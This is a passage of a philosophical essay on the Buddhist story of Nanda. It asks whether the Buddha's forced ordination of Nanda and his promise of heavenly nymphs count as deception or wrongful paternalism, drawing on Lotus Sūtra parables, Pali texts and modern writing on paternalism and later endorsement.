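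Good motives and results may excuse a lie, but it is hard to see how they could stop it from being a lie. By Nance's definition, the father lied if he told the children that there were three kinds of cart outside and knew that there were not. But Nance also reports that Śāriputra treats lying and skilful means as alternatives, so that a person who does one is not doing the other. Śāriputra is therefore not saying that skilful people may lie, though modern readers often take the parable that way. Goodman (2011), for example, in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, reads the sūtra as permitting people to deceive others for their own benefit.

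Tan uses the parable to show how much better the Buddha treated Nanda than the father treated his children. The father, Tan writes, "clearly lied", whereas Nanda's nymphs were really there. Tan is right about the words themselves, since the father misdescribed what was outside the door and the Buddha showed Nanda exactly what he was offering. But the father did better in other respects. As Cheung observes, he gave the children better carts than he had promised. The children also found out the truth within minutes. Nanda got no nymphs, and the awakening he received instead was a different kind of thing from what he had been promised, though any Buddhist would call it better.

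Another parable in the *Lotus* describes conduct worse than anything in Nanda's story. A physician's children have swallowed poison, and some of them refuse the antidote. He goes away and has a messenger tell them that he is dead, and the shock brings them to their senses. The *Lotus* clears the physician of falsehood too, but Cheung points out that the physician plainly told the messenger to lie.

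The other parable is closer to Nanda's case. A guide is leading travellers through a wilderness to a city of treasure, and they want to turn back. He conjures a city where they can rest, and once they have recovered he makes it vanish and tells them to go on. Nanda also wants to turn back, and heaven gives him a reason to continue towards a goal he does not yet care about. If the nymphs were only a vision, the resemblance is very close. If they were real, the Buddha was more truthful than the guide, because he didn't invent the stopping place. But the guide admits what he has done before the journey continues, and the Buddha in the Udāna never does.

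Cheung also finds a precedent in Pali literature, in the commentator Dhammapāla's story of Kisā Gotamī, a grieving mother who carries her dead child about, asking for medicine. The Buddha tells her to bring him a mustard seed from any house where nobody has died. She goes from door to door, learns that every family has lost someone and accepts her child's death. The Buddha told no lie, since an instruction is neither true nor false, but Cheung thinks he clearly meant her to believe that such a house might exist. If so, the Pali Buddha helped both Kisā Gotamī and Nanda with a false hope. But Kisā Gotamī discovers the truth by doing what the Buddha asked, while Nanda could have gone on training for his nymphs for years if other people had not spoken up.

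### The hook of desire

The *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, another Mahāyāna scripture, has a verse that is closer to Nanda's story than the parable of the burning house is. It describes bodhisattvas, who have vowed to become buddhas for the sake of all beings. Some deliberately become courtesans, catch lustful men with the hook of desire, and afterwards lead them to the wisdom of a buddha.

The order of events and the kind of desire are the same as in Nanda's cure. The bodhisattvas use lust on men they mean to free from it, as the Buddha does when he shows Nanda the nymphs. The monks in the Dhammapada commentary who speak of "bait" have the same idea. The father in the *Lotus*, by contrast, uses his children's love of toys to get them out of the house, but he isn't trying to cure them of it.

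The courtesans are further from lying than the Buddha was, in that they make no promise or statement in the verse. A client may even get what he came for, since the verse doesn't specify whether he does. But they hide their purpose more thoroughly than the Buddha hid his. A man who visits a courtesan has no reason to suspect that she is trying to end his interest in women, whereas Nanda might have wondered why his own teacher, who was famous for opposing sensual desire, was suddenly offering him five hundred women.

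Anālayo suggests that one could, to some extent, call Nanda's story "proto-tantra", a reference to the even later Buddhist traditions that use desire as part of the path.

### Was this already skilful means?

Scholars disagree about whether earlier Buddhists had the idea of a teacher who misleads people for their own good. Federman argues that they did not. Everyone agrees that the Buddha of the Pali canon adapted his teaching to his listeners, but Federman finds it confusing to call this skilful means. He argues that the Buddha means what he says in the Pali texts. There the Buddha compares his teaching to a raft that a traveller should leave behind after crossing a river, but he doesn't hide where the raft is going. In the *Lotus*, by contrast, he reveals that the goals he had set his earlier disciples were not final and that he had used them to draw people towards buddhahood. Federman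 believes that Mahāyāna authors developed this idea to change the doctrine without condemning what the Buddha had already taught.

Federman claims that the Pali canon never shows religious goals "put forward only for the sake of achieving different" ones. Nanda's story looks like an obvious exception, since on Tan's reading of the Udāna the Buddha does this with the nymphs. Federman also counts only one passage in the Pali discourses where the term for skilful means refers to the Buddha's teaching, a verse about a boatman who ferries people across a river. That count leaves out Nanda's own verse about a Buddha "skilled in means". Anālayo adds that the commentary applies the boatman verse to the disciple Sāriputta (Śāriputra in Sanskrit), not the Buddha.

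This damages Federman's case less than it seems to. Anālayo shows that Nanda's verse could easily refer to ordinary instruction. In other discourses the Buddha tells Nanda to live in the forest, beg for his food and wear robes made of rags. The Buddha also explains that Nanda stays celibate by guarding his senses, eating moderately, staying wakeful and watching his feelings, perceptions and thoughts come and go. Anyone might call this teaching skilful, even though it involves no trick.

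The Udāna's account of the nymphs is a better counterexample, but it may also be later, since Anālayo dates the Udāna's prose after most of the material in the four main collections of Pali discourses. He describes the promise as a "ruse" to keep Nanda celibate, calls the idea "problematic" and sees the beginnings of a new conception of skilful means in the story. His reading seems to reconcile the evidence best. Federman is right about most of the canon, and Nanda's story shows some Buddhists moving towards the later view before Mahāyāna authors had worked it out.

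Körtvélyesi and colleagues report that Buddhists regard Nanda's story as the model of a deception excused by its aim. Readers who do so are interpreting the story from that later view. Tan quotes and disputes a comment on the Udāna that does the same, according to which the Buddha "deceives an individual into doing, through the wrong motive", something that benefits him. This comment confuses deceiving someone with giving him the wrong motive. A father who pays his son to read gives him the wrong motive, but he doesn't deceive him. Nanda's motive was certainly wrong for a monk, and his companions laughed at him for it, but it doesn't follow that he had a false belief. To decide whether he did, we have to look at what the Buddha left unsaid.

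Others doubt that skilful means should be discussed in terms of deception. Reeves objects to the translation "expedient", because in English an expedient act usually serves the agent at the cost of principle, while in the *Lotus* such acts are always for someone else's benefit. He prefers "appropriate means" and judges them by whether they actually help. Schroeder (2011), in *Truth, deception, and skillful means in the Lotus Sūtra*, goes further. He argues that skilful means in the *Lotus* are a way of criticising Buddhist claims to truth, whereas scholars usually treat them as a vehicle for a truth that the teacher already has. If that is right, it is too simple to ask whether the father's words matched the facts.

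Schroeder's argument may suit a scripture about the status of Buddhist doctrine, but it does little to defend the Buddha's promise to Nanda. The promise concerned five hundred particular nymphs, not a doctrine whose truth might depend on the listener's stage of understanding. Nanda had good reason to think he would get the nymphs.

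## Was it wrong to override Nanda's wishes if he was later grateful?

In Aśvaghoṣa's poem and the Pali commentaries, the Buddha makes Nanda a monk against his will some time before promising him nymphs, so that act would need defending even if the promise were completely honest. At the end of the poem, Nanda defends it by thanking the Buddha for rescuing him. His thanks count in the Buddha's favour, but less than they first seem to, because the training he had not wanted also taught him to value what it gave him. Nanda also could not speak for Sundarī, whose husband the Buddha had taken away.

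### How Nanda became a monk

Aśvaghoṣa begins this part of the story in canto 4, which Cross titles *A Wife's Appeal*. The Buddha comes to Nanda's house to beg for food, but the servants are busy grinding body oils, perfuming clothes and stringing garlands, and nobody gives him anything. Nanda is upstairs, holding a mirror while Sundarī paints her face. When one of the women tells him that his brother has left with nothing, he flinches and begs Sundarī to let him go and pay his respects. He leaves the house to make up for the lapse in manners and expects to be back very soon.

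In Buddhist usage, to "go forth" is to leave home to become a monk. Cross calls canto 5 *Nanda Is Caused to Go Forth*, and Covill's title is blunter, "Nanda is Made to Ordain". Both translators keep a causative form in the Sanskrit, which Cross notes can also mean banishment.

Nanda finds the Buddha in a street so full of admirers that he cannot get near enough to bow. The Buddha sees him turning for home and takes a quieter road, where Nanda catches up and invites him back to eat. The Buddha signals that he will not have a meal. As Nanda bows and gets ready to leave, the Buddha hands him his alms bowl, presumably because a younger brother could hardly drop it or hand it straight back. Nanda tries to sidle away with the bowl, keeping an eye on the Buddha, who, in a way Aśvaghoṣa does not explain, "bamboozled him, by blocking his entrance to the highway".

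Aśvaghoṣa's explanation is that Nanda had only a little wisdom, and his passions were thick as fog. Some people have a strong motive of their own and come free at the slightest touch, while others are led by circumstances and need somebody else's help. Nanda was of the second kind and became absorbed in whomever he depended on. On this view, if the Buddha had left him alone, Nanda would have gone on depending on Sundarī rather than using his own judgement. But if Nanda took on the outlook of whoever was leading him, he would take on the Buddha's outlook too, and might then approve of whatever the Buddha had done.

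At the monastery the Buddha lays a hand on Nanda's head and talks to him about death, grief and the unreliability of pleasure. Nanda is sinking inside, but he answers boldly, "So be it!" The Buddha tells Ānanda to ordain him. When Ānanda calls him over, Nanda comes up meekly but refuses plainly, saying, "I won't go forth." In the Dhammapada commentary he never refuses, because he reveres the Buddha too much to say that he does not want to be a monk.

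Ānanda reports the refusal. After hearing from Nanda how he feels, the Buddha speaks to him again, more sharply. He reminds Nanda that his elder brother and his cousins have all left home. He compares him to a trader who drops out of a desert caravan after someone has put him on the right road, to a man who lies down to sleep in a burning house, and to a condemned man laughing drunkenly on the way to his execution. He tells Nanda to give up the net of delusion that he calls "my love". Finally, the Buddha excuses his harshness by comparing himself to a nurse who holds a baby firmly while she takes dirt out of its mouth, and to a doctor who restrains a patient before giving him bitter medicine.

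Nanda now promises to do everything the Buddha tells him. Ānanda leads him off, holding him close as he writhes, and cuts off his hair while Nanda's eyes fill with tears. Nanda's wet face hangs down like a lotus drooping in the rain.

Nanda said yes, then no, then yes again, and it would be generous to call the last yes consent. He was in a place he had not chosen to go to, facing a man who was both his elder brother and the most revered teacher in the country. When he refused, he only got a second, harsher speech, and he was still struggling when Ānanda took hold of him. Someone defending the ceremony could point out that he gave his last answer after hearing reasons and without any threat of punishment, and that people do change their minds when they listen to an argument.

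The Buddha uses the nurse and the doctor to excuse sharp words, as he uses Prince Abhaya's baby in the Pali discourse on speech. But the nurse and the doctor both hold somebody down, which is closer to what Ānanda is about to do than to a speech. Using these comparisons also assumes what most needs an argument, that Nanda's wishes could be overridden. Nobody asks a baby's permission, and a delirious patient's objections may not count for much, but Nanda was a grown man who had come out to apologise to his brother.

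### The father's complaint

In a story in the Pali monastic code, the Buddha's father, Suddhodana, objects to such ordinations. The Buddha, visiting Kapilavatthu, has his young son Rāhula ordained. Suddhodana tells him that it hurt greatly when the Buddha left home, that it hurt again when Nanda did, and that losing Rāhula is worst of all. A father's love for his son, he says, cuts through skin, flesh, sinew and bone to the marrow. He asks that monks not ordain a son without his parents' permission. The Buddha agrees and makes it an offence for a monk to do so.

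The story shows that early Buddhists could admit these ordinations had caused real suffering. But they conceded less on Nanda's behalf than one might hope. Suddhodana complains of his own pain and does not mention that Nanda was unwilling. The rule gives parents a say, so it would have helped Nanda only if his father had refused. The Buddha does not offer to send Nanda or Rāhula home.

Elsewhere the code does protect the candidate. A newly ordained monk behaves badly, and when the others correct him, he answers that he never asked them to ordain him. The Buddha then forbids monks to ordain anyone who has not asked. The rule is practical, because a man who did not choose the rules has a ready excuse for ignoring them. Still, under this rule nobody could properly have shaved Nanda's head that day.

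Aśvaghoṣa leaves out the father's complaint. In his last canto, the Buddha tells the awakened Nanda that he may now fittingly call King Śuddhodana his father, as if these events had brought the family honor.

### The ordination and the promise are different acts

The ordination and the promise of nymphs need different defences, though critics and defenders of the Buddha often discuss them as a single act. The Buddha pushed Nanda into the ordination after Nanda had refused. Nobody held Nanda or blocked his way when he accepted the offer of nymphs, and in the Udāna, which has no forced ordination, he accepts quite happily.

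Cheung uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interfering with someone against their will and justifying it by saying they will be better off. Nanda's ordination in canto 5 fully meets this definition. The promise does not obviously meet it, because it appealed to what Nanda wanted. But Cheung also quotes Goodman's definitions, which cover deception as well as coercion. Under those, the promise counts as paternalism if the Buddha misled Nanda, as he probably did in the poem.

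Nanda's acceptance of the promise cannot excuse the ordination. A customer locked in a shop may be glad to be offered a fair price and still object to being locked in. The ordination also made the promise more effective, because Nanda had already lost his hair and his home and was ashamed to take off the robe. If the Buddha had made the offer while Nanda was holding the mirror for Sundarī, Nanda could have weighed it against a life he still had.

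The promise can fairly be criticized for being designed to change what Nanda wanted without his knowledge, though he could still have been free to refuse it. In the northern version, the promise is harder to separate from the overriding of his wishes, because the Buddha keeps obstructing Nanda's escape from the monastery until the journey to heaven.

### Was Nanda fit to decide for himself?

Paternalism is called weak when it overrides impaired judgement and strong when it overrides sound judgement. Most people accept some weak paternalism, such as stopping a sleepwalker from leaving through a window. Strong paternalism is much harder to justify, so whether it was wrong to override Nanda's wishes depends largely on whether his judgement was impaired.

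Nanda's judgement was not at its best. He was too much in love to listen to the monk who preached to him, and in heaven he forgot his wife after one look at the nymphs, which suggests that he did not know his own heart as well as he thought. But he ran a household, understood what the Buddha was proposing and gave a clear answer. In canto 7 he argues at length for going home, citing precedents. If being a young husband in love made him unfit to run his own life, then most people have been unfit to run theirs at some time.

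Keown (1998), in *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, criticises the way Buddhist authors picture the Buddha as a doctor or a wise father. He draws on Beauchamp and Childress's "four principles" of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. He finds "an incipient moral paternalism" in Mahāyāna texts and traces it to one version of skilful means. He suggests that authors who apply the idea to ethics give doing good too much weight against respect for a person's own choices.

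Keown is writing about the *Lotus*, but the comparison to a doctor in canto 5 is open to the same criticism. In modern medicine, a competent adult may refuse a treatment even when the doctor is right that it would help. A doctor who held such a patient down to treat him would commit assault. The comparison can therefore excuse the Buddha only if Nanda was not competent, which Aśvaghoṣa would need to show separately.

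The monastic code shows that Buddhists saw a problem with ordaining people who had not asked, and they did not need modern medical ethics to see it. The objection that it is unfair to judge an ancient Indian teacher by the rules of a modern hospital is therefore only partly right, though it is true that nobody in the poem treats autonomy as a principle.

Goodman defends the *Lotus* by questioning how rational ordinary people are. The sūtra's examples look like weak paternalism, since they involve children who are in a fire or have swallowed poison. But the sūtra applies the lesson to normal adults, which people today would call strong paternalism. Goodman explains that Mahāyāna Buddhists see little difference between the two, because they regard ordinary people as so irrational that they resemble the insane in the relevant respects. Kant, who firmly opposed paternalism, held that we must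 see other people as rational. Goodman thinks that recent psychology supports the sūtra's view of people over Kant's. Cheung reports that Goodman is thinking particularly of habits such as smoking, over which people have much less control than they imagine.

If Goodman's Buddhists are right, Nanda's "I won't go forth" deserves no more weight than the protests of a man in a fever. But then his two agreements deserve no weight either, so the Buddha's defenders can't cite them. The same would be true of everyone who has not awakened, so hardly anybody's refusal of anything would count. The distinction between weak and strong paternalism would still exist, but all paternalism towards ordinary people would be weak.

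The psychological evidence shows that people reason badly in predictable ways and can't always break a habit they want to break, but this does not make them resemble the insane in every respect. Someone who has failed to give up smoking ten times may still be able to decide whom to marry and whether to join a monastery. Cheung adds that some Buddhists value generosity, compassion and wisdom above step-by-step reasoning, so it would be rash to assume a modern Western standard of rationality when asking whether someone is fit to choose. That is fair, but a person who fell short of Buddhist wisdom would not necessarily be irrational by any other standard.

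Goodman thinks that some spiritual teachers may be permitted to deceive their students for the students' benefit, but that politicians are not qualified to wield such power. His argument therefore need not lead to political paternalism, because whether someone may interfere depends on their qualifications and not just on how foolish the student or citizen is.

This is a better defense of the Buddha's promise than of the ordination. By the time of the journey to heaven, Nanda was his student, and the possible wrong was deception, which Goodman's permission covers. When the Buddha handed him the bowl, Nanda was not yet his student in that sense. He became one through the coerced ordination, which is the act that needs defending.

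In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes between overriding a choice that is mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook, including the outlook of his "true" or "ideal" self, and overriding one that is mistaken only by a standard wholly outside it. Cheung's example of a smoker fits the first description. Suppose a friend keeps saying that she wants to give up cigarettes but keeps putting it off. You consider telling her that the man she likes won't date smokers, without knowing whether it's true. Cheung classes this as strong paternalism because your friend is a rational adult, but you would at least be helping her do something she already wanted to do.

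There are traces of this in Nanda. In canto 4 he is torn between reverence for the Buddha and love for his wife as he leaves the house, and Aśvaghoṣa credits him with a love of dharma. But Nanda had only meant to pay his respects, and one can admire a religious teacher without wanting to live as he does. When the question came up, he said no. The Buddha did appeal to something Nanda cared about when he warned him that separation from loved ones is inevitable, but a man whose wife is waiting at home may reasonably want to enjoy her company for as long as he can. Calling his refusal a mistake requires the Buddhist view that a happy marriage is part of a cycle of suffering from which everyone ought to escape, and Nanda did not yet hold that view. Ānanda's later argument against the nymphs relied much less on beliefs Nanda didn't hold, because Nanda had wanted them on the assumption that they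 would last.

### What his thanks can show

Nanda thanks the Buddha in the last canto, *Knowing & Affirming* in Cross's translation. In verse 40 he marvels at the Buddha's compassion and says he was sunk in the mire of love, a "reluctant refugee" from the terror of rebirth. "Reluctant" translates *akāmaḥ*, which can also mean "free from desire", so Aśvaghoṣa may be punning on Nanda's earlier reluctance and his present freedom from desire. In the next verse Nanda calls the Buddha his brother, guide, father and mother, and says that without him he would have been finished. Later he asks how he could ever repay him.

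If Cross has the main sense of *akāmaḥ* right, Nanda remembers that he was unwilling and is grateful anyway. That would make his approval more impressive than if he had forgotten his objection or persuaded himself that he had wanted this all along.

The Buddha tells Nanda that "today" he has truly gone forth, because going forth works only in a person who has conquered himself. He also admits that he had hoped from the start to see Nanda living as a forest beggar. With the first remark, he comes close to conceding that the ceremony in canto 5, where Nanda's hair was cut, did not truly make him a monk. On this account, Nanda became a monk through his own achievement, and the ceremony only put him where he could achieve it.

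Later endorsement is people's approval of an intervention after it has changed them. Cheung says that one thing to consider before deceiving a friend is whether she will reproach you when she finds out or be grateful, as the children in the *Lotus* were. This is sensible, and most of us would think worse of the Buddha if Nanda had ended up resentful. But changing someone's values can itself make them approve of the change. If I hypnotized you into loving stamp collecting, you would probably thank me for introducing you to stamps.

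Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how much being glad later can justify. In her example of the reasoning at its best, she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. The same reasoning often goes wrong when people apply it to bigger decisions. If a drug would warp your view of the world so that you made terrible choices and were delighted with them, you would be glad you had taken it, but that would not be a reason to take it.

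The drug makes people unreasonable, so Harman looks for cases where the later gladness is reasonable but still doesn't show that the earlier choice was right. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will come to love the child and will not wish that she had waited. Her preference is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that she should conceive at fourteen, because the preference depends on her love for a particular child, and she has no such child to love before conceiving. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable at one time without having been reasonable earlier, even if the person has learned nothing misleading in between.

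Harman's army example is closer to Nanda's case. In peacetime, someone who is rather lazy and likes to challenge authority wonders whether to join the reserves. Army life would make her tough and respectful of authority, and it would also make her value those traits. She can predict that she will be glad she joined. Harman admits that this may look like good reasoning, but argues that it isn't. The same training will produce both the recruit's new traits and her approval of them.

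Harman does not think we can identify the mistake by dismissing every approval that depends on the act it approves of. That rule would also reject her reasoning about the paper, since she would not be glad of having worked if she had gone to the film. In her view, expecting to be glad we did something is usually a good reason to think we should do it, since we are usually glad because it was better. But that reason can be cancelled if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to somebody or from being unable to identify with the person we would otherwise have been.

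The last of these fits Nanda. He can no longer identify with the man who hurried home to Sundarī, and he describes that man's love in borrowed terms, as a mire. In canto 5, Aśvaghoṣa says the Buddha wished to lift Nanda out of "the mire of love", and the Buddha compares him to a trader who has dropped out of a caravan. When Nanda gives thanks thirteen cantos later, he says that he was sunk in a mire and would have been like a straggler from a caravan. A poet may repeat an image for the pleasure of it, and students do pick up their teachers' phrases. But Nanda is judging his old life by the standards of the man who took him out of it, as one would expect of someone who became absorbed in whomever he depended on.

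A Buddhist can reasonably reply that Nanda's training is the opposite of Harman's drug, because it let him see the world accurately for the first time. Nanda has also tried both lives, and he compares himself to a god who has tasted nectar and no longer wants earthly food. If liberation really is better, we may trust his gladness as we trust Harman's gladness about her paper.

But this reply depends on the claim that awakening improves a person's judgement. Anyone who accepts that claim already has a strong reason to think the Buddha did Nanda a great service, and anyone who doubts it can regard the gratitude as another effect of the training. Nanda's word is good evidence that he is no longer suffering, but weaker evidence that he would have been worse off with his wife, since he can no longer want what that life offered. The warmth of his thanks doesn't settle the matter either. Harman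 imagines a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that she should not have a fifth child. If she has one anyway, she will be gladder that she had the child than she would ever have been about deciding not to.

Harman is also discussing people who choose for themselves. Even if Nanda could have reasoned soundly that he would be glad to be a monk, that would not by itself justify his brother in acting on that reasoning after Nanda had said no.

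### Sweets, chess and music

If approval that comes from changed values were worthless, much of education would be hard to justify. Children rarely want to learn the things they are later glad to know, and teachers have long used rewards to get them started. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy a week for playing and the same again for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible.

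MacIntyre uses the example to explain what he calls a practice. *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from the same book, defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people achieve goods "internal" to the activity. Chess and farming qualify, but planting turnips and playing noughts and crosses do not. Money, status and candy are external goods, which people could get in other ways. Only people who play chess properly can gain its internal goods, such as a certain strategic imagination. Internal goods can also include a whole way of living. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on a University of Edinburgh blog, notes that MacIntyre counts the life of a painter among the internal goods of portrait painting, alongside the portraits.

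A child who plays chess only for candy has every reason to cheat if it can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually come to play for reasons found in chess itself, and will then see that cheating would defeat the purpose. Nanda's bargain looks very similar. The holy life is clearly a practice, and the nymphs are an external reward. Nanda meets the terms of the bargain without pursuing the purpose of the holy life, like a child who moves the pieces when nobody is looking. Few people would accuse MacIntyre of wronging the child, which suggests that the Buddha did not wrong Nanda either.

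The child, however, has not refused to play. It has no particular desire to learn chess, but it gives up nothing it loves and can stop whenever the candy no longer seems worth the effort. The candy corresponds to the promise of nymphs, but nothing in MacIntyre's story corresponds to the bowl, the blocked road or the razor. The child also gets its candy every week, while Nanda has to die before he can have the nymphs.

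The two cases also differ in how the practice affects the desire for the reward. A good chess player can still enjoy sweets. She has added an interest without losing her old values, so she can compare the two pleasures. The holy life is supposed to end the desire that the nymphs appealed to, along with Nanda's desire for his wife, so his later approval comes from someone who has lost his old values.

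Callard's account of aspiration offers a better answer to the suspicion about changed values. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she considers people who take up something before they can fully see its value, such as someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. This person can't act on a love of music she doesn't have yet, so she acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value she grasps only dimly. She knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

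People who aspire in this way may reward themselves, for instance with chocolate for sitting through a symphony. They use the chocolate because it helps them come to love the music, and they would give it up if it stopped helping. When such a person eventually loves music and is glad that she persevered, the change in her values is no reason to distrust her gladness, because she was trying to change them and has become more or less the person she was trying to be.

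Nanda was not doing this when he became a monk, or when he accepted the nymphs. He knew he took no delight in the holy life, but he wanted to leave it and didn't see his lack of delight as a defect to correct. In heaven, he wanted women. The Buddha could see how the nymphs might lead to something better, but an aspirant has to have some sense of that herself, and Nanda had none. Nor was he bribing himself, since the Buddha had chosen both the bribe and the goal.

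Nanda starts to fit Callard's description only when he gives up the guarantee and asks to learn a teaching he does not yet understand. From then on, he works towards a good he can't fully see, sustained by confidence in his teacher. Much of what he is grateful for in canto 18 is help he requested, and there is no reason to be suspicious of that gratitude. But he also thanks the Buddha for rescuing him when he was unwilling, during the earlier period when he had asked for nothing and had said no. For that period, we have only the testimony of the person he became because of the rescue.

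### What the Buddha owed Sundarī

Nanda can be grateful only on his own behalf, and Sundarī never agreed to lose her husband. When Nanda asks to go to the Buddha, she trembles and clings to him, but says she will not stand in the way of his religious duty. She warns that if he dawdles, she will keep waking him in the night and refuse to talk to him. She also promises that if he is back before her face-paint dries, she will embrace him wearing nothing but scented oil. Nanda answers, "I will, my little vixen." His reply is playful, but it is still a promise, and she lets him go because she trusts it.

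The Buddha therefore made Nanda break his word as well as leave his wife. Aśvaghoṣa doesn't say whether the Buddha knew of the promise. The Buddha did know that Nanda had a wife and longed to return to her, and in canto 5 he treats this purely as Nanda's problem. People who praise the Buddha for keeping his promise about the nymphs seldom mention Nanda's broken promise.

Aśvaghoṣa devotes most of canto 6 to Sundarī. She waits for Nanda at a window, and when he does not come she wonders why a man who always kept his promises has broken this one. She suspects another woman. Then an attendant tells her that the Buddha has made Nanda a monk and that Nanda was in tears. Sundarī weeps, screams, paces, throws off her garlands and tears her clothes. The Buddha never hears the poem's best short argument against the ordination, which comes from one of the women trying to comfort Sundarī. This woman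 predicts that Nanda will come home, and asks what is wrong with a man taking off the robe if he took it against his will.

The Buddha's arguments to Nanda do little to justify how he treated Sundarī. He told Nanda that loved ones must eventually part, but that doesn't entitle a third person to separate a married couple, any more than a thief may take a purse because its owner can't keep it forever. He also could not treat her as a patient refusing medicine, because he offered her none.

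In canto 18 Nanda mentions his wife only to say that he is no longer concerned about "the person there", whom he lists with the nymphs and the gods. The Buddha tells him to teach others, and predicts that the townspeople will be amazed to hear a man once so full of passion preaching liberation. He also says that when Nanda's wife hears how steadfast he is, she will surely follow his example, talk to other women about dispassion, and take no pleasure in life at the palace.

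By Buddhist standards this is a happy ending, because Sundarī too would be on the way to freedom, but it is a weak defence of what the Buddha did to her. He made the prediction long after she had lost her husband, and the poem ends without showing whether it came true. Nanda goes into town to beg and teach, but Aśvaghoṣa doesn't mention a visit home. Nanda also gives a speech approving of what happened to him, while Sundarī never gets to say whether she approves. The Buddha predicts only that she will imitate Nanda, not that she will forgive anyone. Even if she did lose her taste for palace life, that might be because her husband had gone for good, not because she had learned anything about liberation.

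The monastic code gave later wives no more protection. A man did not need his wife's permission to become a monk, although a woman needed her parents' permission to become a nun and, if she was married, her husband's too. In one Pali commentator's account, Nanda's wife becomes a nun after her husband, her mother and the Buddha have all left home, and she asks herself what there is for her to do in the house. The commentator says she joined out of love for her family, not faith.

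## Who does Buddhist tradition allow to use such methods?

In at least three other discourses, the Buddha condemns the reason he gave Nanda for staying celibate. His defenders can answer that he was unusually well qualified to take the risk. He could see into other people's minds, he had no desires of his own to satisfy, and he stood by Nanda until the cure was complete. Some Mahāyāna authors extend the permission to bodhisattvas, who are not yet buddhas. Critics worry about teachers who wrongly believe they qualify.

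### The motive the Buddha condemned elsewhere

Discourse 16 of the *Majjhima Nikāya* lists five "shackles of the heart" that stop a monk from making progress. In theravadan.pages.dev's *Cetokhilasutta*, the first is craving for sensual pleasures, and the fifth is living the holy life in the hope of becoming a god. While a monk holds this hope, his mind does not incline towards effort, and he cannot grow in the training until he gives it up. According to a note in nikaya2.vercel.app's *Sutta 16*, the commentator understood all five as kinds of greed that clench the mind like a fist.

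Nanda was already craving sensual pleasure when he went to heaven, and he came back also hoping to be reborn there. His later conduct fits the discourse, since he began to work hard only after he became ashamed of his bargain.

The same discourse ends by comparing the training to a hen sitting on her eggs. If she sits on them properly, the chicks will hatch whether or not she wishes for it. The Buddha applies the comparison only to a monk who has already broken the shackles, so it does not cover one who is training for heaven. Defenders of the Buddha therefore cannot use it to argue that Nanda's training would have freed him whatever he hoped to get from it.

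In discourse 7.50 of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha treats the hope of heaven as a sexual fault. In the translation *Copulation*, he tells a brahmin named Jāṇussoṇin that a man who never sleeps with a woman may still be "fettered by the fetter of sexuality". The man may enjoy having a woman massage him, joking with her, gazing into her eyes, listening through a wall to women laughing, remembering how he used to play with a woman, or watching a householder enjoy himself. Or he may be living the holy life in order to become a god. An essay on Zugang zur Einsicht, a German Buddhist website, explains that all of these keep the mind on sex and sensual pleasure despite outward abstinence. By this account, the Buddha got Nanda to stop brooding over a woman by giving him another fault from the same list.

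The discourse also weakens the defence that Nanda never touched a nymph, because in it the Buddha refuses to limit the fault to the physical act. Its Pali title, *Methuna Sutta*, contains the same word for sexual intercourse that Ānanda used when speaking to the lovesick nun.

Discourse 3.18 of the same collection is about shame. In Dhamma.gift's *Deva*, the Buddha asks his monks if they would be "repelled, humiliated, and disgusted" were wanderers from other sects to ask whether they live the holy life in order to be reborn among the gods. The monks agree that they would. The three Pali verbs are *aṭṭīyati*, *harāyati* and *jigucchati*. The narrator of the Udāna uses the same verbs in the same order when Nanda's friends call him a hireling, describing him as *aṭṭīyamāno harāyamāno jigucchamāno* (Ancient Buddhist Texts). Tan (2016), in *(Tika) Deva Sutta*, reports that the commentator explained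 the last verb as the kind of disgust people feel towards dung.

Tan also notes that the three verbs are very common in the discourses, so the shared wording does not prove that either author knew the other passage. But it means that Nanda reacted as the Buddha thought a good monk should. It may also help explain how mockery could end a desire, which the Udāna leaves unclear. In discourse 3.18 the Buddha reasons that monks who are disgusted by the question must also be disgusted with heavenly beauty and happiness. If early Buddhists understood the feeling this way, Nanda's shame was already turning him against the nymphs. But he was worse off than the imagined monks, because what people said about him was true.

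The Buddha accepted some people's wish for heaven. In *The People of Bamboo Gate*, some householders tell him that they want a home crowded with children, sandalwood, gold and silver, and a heavenly rebirth when they die. He agrees to teach them. Tan cites another discourse in which people who develop faith, virtue, learning, generosity and wisdom can aspire to any good rebirth they like. So the Buddha was offering Nanda something that he thought good conduct could achieve and that a layman could reasonably want, but it was a problematic goal for Nanda because he was a monk.

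The Japanese Buddhist philosopher Inoue Enryō (1858–1919) thought that the Buddha had used the promise of heaven widely. Schulzer (2019), in *Soteriological Pragmatism and Psychotherapy*, quotes his view that the Buddha let followers of the brahmins go on believing in heavenly rewards because they knew of nothing better. The belief served as a ladder, or as sugar in a bitter medicine. This explanation fits the people of Bamboo Gate better than Nanda, who had already joined an order with a higher aim. The Buddha was directing him back to a lower aim, which makes sense only if the Buddha had good reason to think that Nanda would return to the higher one.

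### What qualified the Buddha

The Udāna does not explain why the Buddha could safely take this risk, so his defenders have to rely on other texts about him. The most useful is discourse 6.44 of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*. In Dhamma.gift's *Migasālā*, a laywoman of that name questions Ānanda about her father, Purāṇa, who gave up sex and lived apart, and her uncle Isidatta, who lived contentedly with his wife. When they died, the Buddha declared that both had become once-returners, two stages short of full awakening, and had gone to the same heaven. Migasālā asks how this can be right, and Ānanda can only answer that the Buddha declared it.

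When the Buddha hears about this, he calls Migasālā a foolish woman "with a woman's intellect", though in the Chinese parallel he insults only her, not women in general. He then describes pairs of people who seem outwardly alike. Both may be gentle and pleasant to live with, or both may be prone to anger and conceit, but only one has taken in the teaching and is heading for something better. People who judge by appearances will rate the two the same, and they will suffer for it. "I alone, or one like me, may pass judgment on people", he tells Ānanda. The commentator explains that judging people requires knowing how sharp or dull their faculties are. Purāṇa was the more virtuous of the brothers and Isidatta the wiser.

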